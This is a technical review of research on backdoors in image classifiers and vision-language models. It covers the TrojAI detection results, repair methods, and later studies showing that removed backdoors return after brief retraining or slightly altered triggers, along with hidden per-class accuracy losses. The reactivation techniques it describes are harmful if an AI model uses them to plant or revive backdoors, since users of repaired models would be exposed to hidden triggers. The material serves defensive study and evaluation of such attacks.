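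Some triggers also worked on only one class. A polygon might make a model label pictures of class 2 as class 3 but have no effect on pictures of class 5. NIST trained the models to do this by adding the same polygon to pictures of other classes and leaving their labels correct. Neural Cleanse would struggle with such a trigger because it searches for one change that sends pictures of every class to the target. A defender could search one source class at a time, but some of the September 2022 models had 120 classes, which gives 120 × 119 = 14,280 pairs of source and target.

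A detector can wrongly flag an inaccurate model as backdoored, because both kinds of model misclassify pictures. Adversarial examples can also cause detection errors, because they work on models that have no backdoor. NIST therefore aimed for high accuracy and made the models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could. It also trained the early models from different random starting weights, so that a detector could not compare each suspect model with a known starting point.

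### Detection results

The teams settled on two approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Weight analysis calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as the average and spread in each layer, and trains a classifier on the published models to tell clean ones from backdoored ones.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger reconstruction by groups at Purdue University, SRI and Indiana University.

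| Round | Hidden test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

Other detectors did better in September 2022. NIST later analysed 96 submissions that had done well in that round and found an average AUC of 0.92. The report has no comparable table of weight analysis results for image classification. In a February 2023 round on object detection, where the model also has to locate objects in the picture, weight analysis had an AUC of 0.75 and Purdue's trigger reconstruction had 0.93.

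The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores about 0.69. Indiana's August 2020 detector scored 6.19, although its AUC of 0.71 was better than guessing. Teams learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1, which improved their scores without improving detection. The programme eventually switched to AUC.

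An AUC of 0.92 is less reassuring for someone checking a downloaded model. It roughly corresponds to catching 85% of backdoored models while wrongly flagging 15% of clean ones. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so about 85% of the flagged models would have one. If only one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, about 5% of the flagged models would have one.

The best evidence for the value of hidden models comes from the February 2021 round. Three successive submissions from the Purdue group's team did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets, so testing on the published models alone would have been misleading. The team's next submission did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones. NIST found that the teams it examined did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions had apparently not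 led to overfitting on the test set.

Hidden models from the same round still resemble the published ones, so a good score does not show that a detector works elsewhere. When NIST ran detectors from three rounds on models from the other rounds, none of the Purdue team's December 2020 submissions did well on the February 2021 models. The team's February 2021 submissions were more general, and some also did well on the August 2020 models. NIST's *Results*, the leaderboard's documentation, warns that scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

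### Repairing image models

The programme's one mitigation round for image models began in June 2024. Each submitted program received an unlabelled mixture of clean and backdoored models and had to return versions in which triggers no longer worked. It could also add steps that checked or altered images while the model was in use, so "mitigation" here includes methods that leave the backdoor in place.

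The round had 287 published models but only 24 hidden ones, and no holdout set. NIST's public record of the hidden set, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), lists 288 models but describes them as training data, so the number probably comes from the record for the published set.

NIST scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before)

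For a model that never had a backdoor, the first factor is 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts. Multiplying the two factors avoids a flaw in the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which can rank a ruined model above an untouched one. A repair that stops every attack but lowers clean accuracy from 93% to 10% has a fidelity of 0.11. But neither fidelity nor DER measures whether the repaired model assigns triggered pictures to their true class.

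Reese and colleagues give results for three methods. Two are versions of Permutation Symmetric Meta Analysis (PSMA), from SRI, which uses a second network to monitor the suspect model:

1. The defender runs 300 clean reference pictures through the suspect model and records its activations.
2. When a new picture arrives, the second network compares its activations with those of the reference pictures.
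3. One version then decides whether to reject the picture. The other replaces the activations with corrected ones, so that the model can still classify it.

SRI trained the second network on 288 classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of which had backdoors, using both clean and triggered pictures. The third method is a simple form of weight pruning, which the report does not describe further.

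| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 (0.94 in the text) |

The lower figure for the last method is probably correct. If half of the models were clean and the original accuracies and ASRs were close to 100%, the other columns give average fidelities of 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94.

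On the same assumptions, a method that did nothing would score 0 on every backdoored model and 1 on every clean one, for an average of 0.5. Weight pruning scored only slightly higher. It stopped most attacks but also reduced the clean models' accuracy by about half.

PSMA with corrected activations did far better, but it had the unusual advantage of a second network trained on many models with known backdoors and on pictures containing their triggers. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of attack would have no such examples. The method also depends on its reference pictures. In a separate test on the September 2022 models, using pictures from a different source raised the ASR from 17.8% to 29.0% and lowered clean accuracy from about 97% to 91%. Even five poisoned pictures among the 300 raised the ASR to 25.7%.

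The teams also developed methods that change the model itself, though the report has no scores for them in this round:

- **SEAM** trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it with correct labels. RNP, the pruning method that also damages the model first, relies on the backdoor surviving that damage. The two methods damage the model differently, so both could be right.
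- **ETF-FT** replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes the rest. This is close to the frozen random layer that Min and colleagues tested.
- **MergeGuard** merges neighbouring layers to remove neurons involved in the backdoor, and its developers designed it to work on transformers as well as convolutional networks.

Reese and colleagues write that SEAM and ETF-FT seemed to do well on fidelity, but they give no figures, so this is hard to assess. Reese, the programme's manager, also gave no figures when calling distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, "a pretty reliable mitigation" in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*. NAD's weak results in BackdoorBench are a reason to doubt that claim, although NAD's student is a copy of the backdoored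 model rather than a smaller network.

FT-SAM slightly raised clean accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so the report goes too far in stating that mitigation always lowers it. More importantly, when mitigation does lower accuracy, a defender who repairs every suspect model also reduces the accuracy of models that never had a backdoor. TrojAI measured this loss directly. Despite PSMA's high score, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

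### The case for combining defences

Reese and colleagues recommend using several defences together because none is sufficient alone. They advise organisations to check where their data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor models in use. They also propose a two-stage system in which a fast filter rejects suspicious pictures and a slower method later corrects the model.

The case for combining defences is reasonable if they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of triggered pictures would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same ones. Combining them can also reject more clean pictures, up to 10% if each filter wrongly rejects 5%.

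The report has some evidence that different detectors fail on different models. In the September 2022 round, the Indiana team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models but only 67% of the MobileNet ones. SRI's correctly classified 83% of the ResNet-50 models and 84% of the MobileNet ones. NIST also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team. Combining detectors improved results on the test data, but the benefit on the holdout data varied.

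This supports using several detectors to decide whether to trust a model, but it does not test the proposed combination of filtering and repair. The results for PSMA list rejection and correction separately but not together, and the report has no experiment on combining checks at different stages of a model's life. TrojanZoo offers some indirect support for the combination, since STRIP caught most triggered images from two of the attacks that Fine-Pruning handled worst. But those attacks were fixed, and an attacker who expected both defences could try to design a trigger that evades them.

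### What the hidden models leave out

TrojAI did not test that kind of adaptive attacker either. NIST chose the attacks and built the models before the teams submitted their defences, so no attacker could respond to a particular defence. The published models also showed the teams what kinds of triggers to expect. For image classification, these were patches and colour filters, not the image-dependent noise of SSBA or the warping of WaNet. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that many early rounds used simple attacks.

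It is also hard to tell from the results why a detector fails. Detectors did worse on less accurate models in February 2021 but on more accurate ones in September 2022, and the detectors, networks and datasets had all changed in between. NIST estimated that the settings it analysed for the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which it had examined around 300.

TrojAI's repair scores cannot be compared directly with those in the academic benchmarks, because the report gives no fidelity scores for Fine-Pruning, ANP, FT-SAM or the other methods those benchmarks rank. NIST published the hidden models from the mitigation round in August 2025, so researchers can now run these methods on them, but the models can no longer serve as a hidden test.

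## Repaired models re-examined for returning backdoors and losses in single classes

A repaired model usually passes if its attack success rate (ASR) is low and its overall clean accuracy has hardly changed. Since 2024, several teams have run further tests on models that pass. They found that removed backdoors often come back, that results depend on where the clean repair data comes from, and that overall accuracy can stay steady even when single classes lose a lot of accuracy.

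### Retraining a repaired model

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) comes from the team that introduced FST a year earlier. It tests whether a low ASR means that the backdoor is gone. The team briefly retrained repaired models on a small set of pictures, a few of which had the original trigger and the attacker's label. A model without a backdoor should learn almost nothing from so few examples, so if a repaired model's ASR jumps, part of the backdoor has probably survived.

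For comparison, they ran the same test on models that never had a backdoor and on models repaired by training on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. An actual defender could not do this kind of repair. The table shows averages over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Model | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
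|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

BTI-DBF reconstructs triggers with a generator and trains the model to resist them. PAM is Min and colleagues' own method. For the five older methods, every attack success rate (ASR) was at most 6% after the repair but between about 55% and 100% after retraining. The ASR stayed below 9% in models that had never had a backdoor, so the retraining was not simply teaching the models a new backdoor.

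The test is mainly a diagnostic, because an attacker who supplied a model cannot normally retrain it after the repair. Such retraining could still happen by accident if the user adapts the repaired model to new data that contains the same trigger. Min and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only submit pictures and see the model's outputs. By slightly altering the triggered pictures, the attacker raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points across five repair methods. Alterations designed against one repair method had an average ASR of 32.1% on models repaired with the others.

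Models without a backdoor again had a low ASR in this second test, but this is weaker evidence than in the first because it partly results from how the alterations were designed. An earlier version of the alterations had also fooled clean models, so Min and colleagues added a penalty for fooling a model repaired with the real trigger.

To find out why the backdoors return so easily, they mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its repaired version:

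mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × repaired weights

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For models repaired with the real trigger, the attack success rate stayed low until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored weights. For the other methods, it passed 20% when the backdoored share was somewhere above half. Min and colleagues conclude that most repairs stop too close to the backdoored model.

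FST and D3 push only the final layer away from its old weights. This does not seem to be enough, since FST's models regained an ASR of 93.9%. That is a reason to expect the same problem with D3, which Min and colleagues did not test.

PAM, short for Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move the whole model further away:

minimise over W: L(x, y; W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖)

Here W denotes the current weights, W₀ the backdoored weights and ρ the size of a step from W back towards W₀. At each update, PAM takes this step, calculates the gradient at the resulting point, where the backdoor is stronger, and applies that gradient to W. The training images x are clean images and images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled.

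After retraining, PAM's average ASR was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, although the paper's text reports it as below 4.5% on all three datasets. PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues chose ρ according to the attack, using 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender who does not know the attack could not choose ρ this way, so the CIFAR-10 results are probably somewhat optimistic.

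### Altering the trigger

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first looked for traces of the backdoor inside repaired models. They selected the neurons that reacted most to the trigger in the backdoored model and compared their activations on triggered pictures across three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one. The result is the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC):

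BEC = average over layers of [S(repaired) − S(clean)] / [1 − S(clean)]

S measures how similar a model's activations are to those of the backdoored model, with 1 meaning identical. The BEC is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the backdoored model. If S is 0.8 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean one, the repaired model's BEC is about 0.67.

The BEC stayed well above zero for repaired models whose ASR was close to zero. It was notably high for FST and lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU. Some of this similarity may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, while the clean model is trained separately.

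Zhu, Liang and Wu then altered the triggers slightly to see whether they would work again. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row is for models that never had a backdoor.

| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, attacker knows the weights | Altered trigger, attacker sees only outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
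| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

As the last row shows, the alterations worked almost as well on CIFAR-10 models with no backdoor to reactivate, so most of the effect could come from ordinary adversarial examples. When the attacker sees only outputs, the average success rate is 59.9% on repaired models, just three percentage points higher than on clean ones. Models repaired with SAU were harder to fool than the clean models.

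The results on Tiny ImageNet are better evidence. An attacker who knew the weights succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired models and 39.8% on clean ones. An attacker who could see only the outputs succeeded 40.8% of the time on repaired models and 14.0% on clean ones. Zhu, Liang and Wu are right that repaired models are more vulnerable than clean ones on average, but Min and colleagues' retraining test is much more convincing because retraining barely affected its clean models.

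Adding random noise to input images is not an easy defence. For a model repaired with FT-SAM, the strongest noise tested reduced clean accuracy to about 70% and still left an attack success rate of about 75%.

### Later tests of returning backdoors

Dunnett and colleagues included a similar output-only test in their 2025 paper on the pruning method IMS. They used five attacks and two networks on GTSRB, and repaired the models with 100 clean pictures per class. The average ASR after reactivation was 60.4% for IMS, 61.1% for FT-SAM and 40.3% for SAU. Results varied widely. On a ResNet, the ASR for SAU ranged from 0.4% with BadNets to 70.7% with SSBA. They state that IMS kept the ASR below 50% in half of the cases, but their table shows this in only four of ten.

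These figures lack a comparison with clean models. On GTSRB, Zhu, Liang and Wu's altered triggers fooled clean models about half of the time, so the old backdoor may account for only a small part of an average of 60%.

Another team, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), repeated the retraining test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They also introduced BI-BAU, a repair method that is a form of adversarial training. It searches for changes to clean pictures that affect the model's features as the backdoor does but preserve the pictures' ordinary content, then trains the model on the changed pictures with correct labels. It aims to disrupt the backdoor as much as possible and the normal task as little as possible. The table gives averages over the ten attacks and uses the version of BI-BAU that does not need to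 know the target class.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| With the real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| RNP | 84.6% | 27.2% | 53.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

These results support the main finding, since backdoors returned after most repairs, but the figures for individual defences differ from Min and colleagues' results. For BadNets, retraining raised PAM's ASR from 0% to 58.1%, compared with an increase from 1.1% to 3.9% in the earlier paper. ANP's ASR for BadNets reached only 3.6% after retraining, whereas Min and colleagues had found 100%. Both papers used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so whether a backdoor returns seems to depend heavily on the settings of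 the repair and of the test.

A high ASR after retraining does not always prove that the backdoor survived. With Refool, an attack that uses reflections as triggers, the ASR rose from 2.6% to 70.8% after retraining, even for the model repaired with the real trigger. That model should be about as free of the backdoor as a repaired model can be, so the network may just learn this trigger very quickly.

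BI-BAU did best, but it lowered clean accuracy by about six percentage points. On a vision transformer, it lowered average clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.1%, and accuracy fell to 73.0% for the model with the Blended backdoor. Retraining also brought the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets back up to 55.0% on that network.

Backdoors can also return in repaired vision-language models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, models repaired with Fine-Pruning or CLP regained a high attack success rate (ASR) after further training with as few as 50 poisoned examples. The ASR rose much more slowly in models repaired with the paper's own method.

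### The source of the clean repair data

Benchmarks usually take their repair data from the dataset that the model was trained on. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested what happens when a defender has to find pictures elsewhere. They kept the amount at 5% of the training set and compared five sources:

- clean pictures that the model had seen in training
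- pictures from the same dataset, held out of training
- pictures with altered brightness
- pictures made by a generative model
- for CIFAR-10, matching pictures from ImageNet, reduced to the same size

They tested seven attacks and seven repair methods, and ran the main comparison five times. The next table shows clean accuracy after repairing a BadNets model on CIFAR-10, for six of the methods and the four sources the model had not seen in training.

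| Repair | Held-out | Altered brightness | Generated | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 82.7% |
| NPD | 87.9% | 87.6% | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7% | 88.2% | 86.2% | 76.4% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 89.7% | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| FST | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 77.6% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 87.6% | 88.5% | 79.9% |

The ASR was at most 3.2% in all 24 cases, so the source of the pictures affected accuracy here but not removal of the backdoor. Compared with held-out pictures, generated ones lowered accuracy by at most about 2.5 percentage points, while ImageNet pictures lowered it by between 3.5 and 12.3. ANP and NPD lost less accuracy than the fine-tuning methods, presumably because they change less of the model.

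The losses can be much worse on a harder dataset. When Wei and colleagues repaired Tiny ImageNet models using FT-SAM and generated pictures, the ASR fell below 2% for all three attacks reported, but clean accuracy was only 15.4% to 22.0%, compared with 57.81% for a Tiny ImageNet model without a backdoor in BackdoorBench. A defender with only generated pictures might be better off discarding the model.

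Repairing models with pictures from the training set preserved clean accuracy best but did not always remove the backdoor best. With unseen pictures, for example, plain fine-tuning worked better against the Blended attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that unseen pictures push the weights further from their backdoored values. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning hardly changes a model that already classifies the repair data correctly.

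Wei and colleagues list BackdoorBench and the 2024 study by Dunnett and colleagues among the studies that use images from the training set. People who repair a downloaded model without its training data will therefore probably lose more accuracy than those benchmarks report, although some fine-tuning methods may remove backdoors better in their case.

To reduce the loss, Wei and colleagues propose Guided Input Calibration (GIC), which slightly alters the repair pictures before use:

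minimise over g: L(g(x), y; backdoored model), with ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

Here g(x) is the altered picture and δ limits the change. The alteration makes the backdoored model more confident in the correct label, which should make the picture more like the model's training pictures. With ImageNet pictures, GIC raised accuracy after plain fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of the FT-SAM models to between 39.6% and 45.0%, still a large loss.

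GIC relies on a model that the defender has reason to distrust. For pictures of the target class, the easiest way to raise the model's confidence might be to add something like the trigger. Wei and colleagues therefore limit the size of the change, and they report that the altered pictures do not look like poisoned ones. In their tests, GIC sometimes raised the attack success rate, by at most about one percentage point.

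### Losses that the average hides

Song and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the other half of the usual test, separately for each class. Their September 2026 study covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, with BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware as the main attacks. The six repair methods are plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3. The researchers gave each method clean pictures amounting to 5% of the training set and ran each repair three times with different clean pictures.

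For every method, they saved several versions of the repaired model, for example after different numbers of epochs or at different pruning thresholds. From the versions with an ASR of at most 10%, they chose the one with the highest overall clean accuracy, and then looked at its results in single classes. The chosen models therefore look good by the usual standards, although a defender without the trigger could not choose this way.

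Plain fine-tuning and NAD never got below the limit against Input-Aware, which leaves 48 of the 54 combinations of dataset, attack and method.

For each class c, the preservation loss is the accuracy that the repair took away:

loss in class c = max(0, accuracy before − accuracy after)

The worst-class preservation loss is the largest of these values. The tail preservation loss is the average over the worst 20% of classes, which is two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. GTSRB has 43 classes, so its tail is 8.6 classes and the ninth-worst class is only partly counted. The tail loss shows whether the damage is limited to one class. For example, losses of 30, 0 and 0 points give the same worst-class loss as losses of 30, 28 and 26 points, but a much lower tail loss.

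Overall clean accuracy dilutes such losses:

change in overall accuracy = Σ (share of test pictures in class c) × (accuracy after − accuracy before)

With 100 equally sized classes, a loss of 52 percentage points in one class adds 52 / 100 = 0.52 points to the overall loss, and gains in other classes can offset this. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the three runs, with changes and losses in percentage points.

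| Dataset | Attack | Repair | ASR | Overall change | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Fine-Pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | BadNets | ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | WaNet | ANP | 2.27% | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | 8.35% | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 |
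| CIFAR-100 | Input-Aware | D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB | Input-Aware | I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

The usual measures of a repair can miss large losses in single classes. ANP's repair of the BadNets model on CIFAR-100 lowered overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, but accuracy on one class fell by 52 points. D3's repair of the Input-Aware model left almost no successful attacks and slightly raised overall accuracy, but in each of the three runs the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points.

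Some of the overall gains may come from weak starting models. The Input-Aware model on CIFAR-100 had a clean accuracy of only 63.57% before the repair, so further training on clean pictures could improve many classes and hide losses in others.

### Worst-class figures from 100 test pictures

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, so each picture counts for one percentage point of its class's accuracy. The worst-class loss is the largest of 100 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards.

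Suppose each class has 100 test pictures, and a repair changes whether the model classifies 20 of them correctly, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A class's accuracy would then typically move by about 4.5 points, the square root of 20. Across 100 classes, the worst class would lose about 11 points by chance alone, and the worst 20 would lose an average of about 6 points.

By this rough standard, Fine-Pruning's worst-class loss of 9.67 points could be due to chance. D3's loss of 25 points is too large, because chance would produce a worst-class loss of about 16 points even if D3 had changed the result on 40 of every 100 pictures.

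ANP's 52-point loss is the most reliable of these results because it occurred in the attacker's target class, which Song and colleagues had fixed in advance and so did not pick for its large loss. The target class was also the worst class in all three runs.

Averaging three runs does not remove the bias, because the runs share the same backdoored model and test pictures, and Song and colleagues find the worst class in each run before averaging. They also use only one backdoored model per combination, so the results do not show how much the losses would vary if the attacker trained the model again.

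CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures per class, so ANP's loss of 15.53 points there is much larger than chance would explain. GTSRB results are less reliable for rare signs, because the smallest classes have only 60 test pictures each, about 0.5% of the test set. A repaired model could misclassify every picture of such a sign and lose less than half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

### Which classes lose accuracy

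Hsieh and colleagues had earlier found that removing a backdoor can particularly harm the target class. This is plausible because the backdoor and the normal task both use features that lead to that class. ANP fits this pattern, since the target was the worst-hit class in every run on CIFAR-10 and in every run with BadNets or WaNet on CIFAR-100.

But in 36 of the 48 combinations, the target was never the worst-hit class. With WaNet on GTSRB, the target class lost nothing under any method, while other classes lost up to 16.39 points. Checking only the target class would therefore miss many of the losses, even if the defender knew which class it was.

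The target class is still at higher risk than most classes. On CIFAR-10, it was the worst-hit class in 17 of 46 runs (37%), compared with the 10% expected by chance. Nine of those 17 runs used ANP. On GTSRB, it was the worst-hit in one of 44 runs, as expected by chance.

Different repair methods tend to harm different classes. Song and colleagues compared the worst-hit 20% of classes for each pair of methods, measuring overlap as the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on either. The median overlap was 0.22, with a range from 0.04 to 0.75. For two lists of 20 classes, an overlap of 0.22 means about seven shared classes. Two random lists of 20 from 100 classes would have an overlap of about 0.11, so the methods agree somewhat more than chance. Noise in the per-class figures lowers the overlap, particularly on CIFAR-100, so the true agreement may be higher.

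The main result also holds for two other target classes and two other networks on CIFAR-100, though the size of the losses varies. After ANP repaired WaNet models, the tail loss was 2.63 points on VGG-19, 4.32 on ResNet-18 and 15.42 on PreAct-ResNet18. In a smaller test with clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, RNP's repair of an LC model lowered overall accuracy by 2.05 points and worst-class accuracy by 13.80. Its repair of a SIG model lowered worst-class accuracy by only 1.47 points.

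Song and colleagues also point out that the tail loss stayed above zero when they gave every GTSRB class equal weight in the average. This is weak evidence, because the tail loss cannot be negative and is above zero if even one class has one fewer test picture classified correctly. The size of the losses is more informative.

The repaired models are worse at some classes. The study has no results for repairing models that never had a backdoor, so it cannot show how much of this damage comes from removing the backdoor and how much from retraining or pruning the network with a small set of pictures.

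A defender can measure accuracy losses in single classes without the trigger, but needs enough labelled pictures. On CIFAR-100, 5% of the training set is about 25 pictures per class, and the repair needs some of those. If five per class are left for checking, each one counts for 20 percentage points of that class's accuracy. A check this small could reveal a 52-point loss but not reliably a 10-point one.
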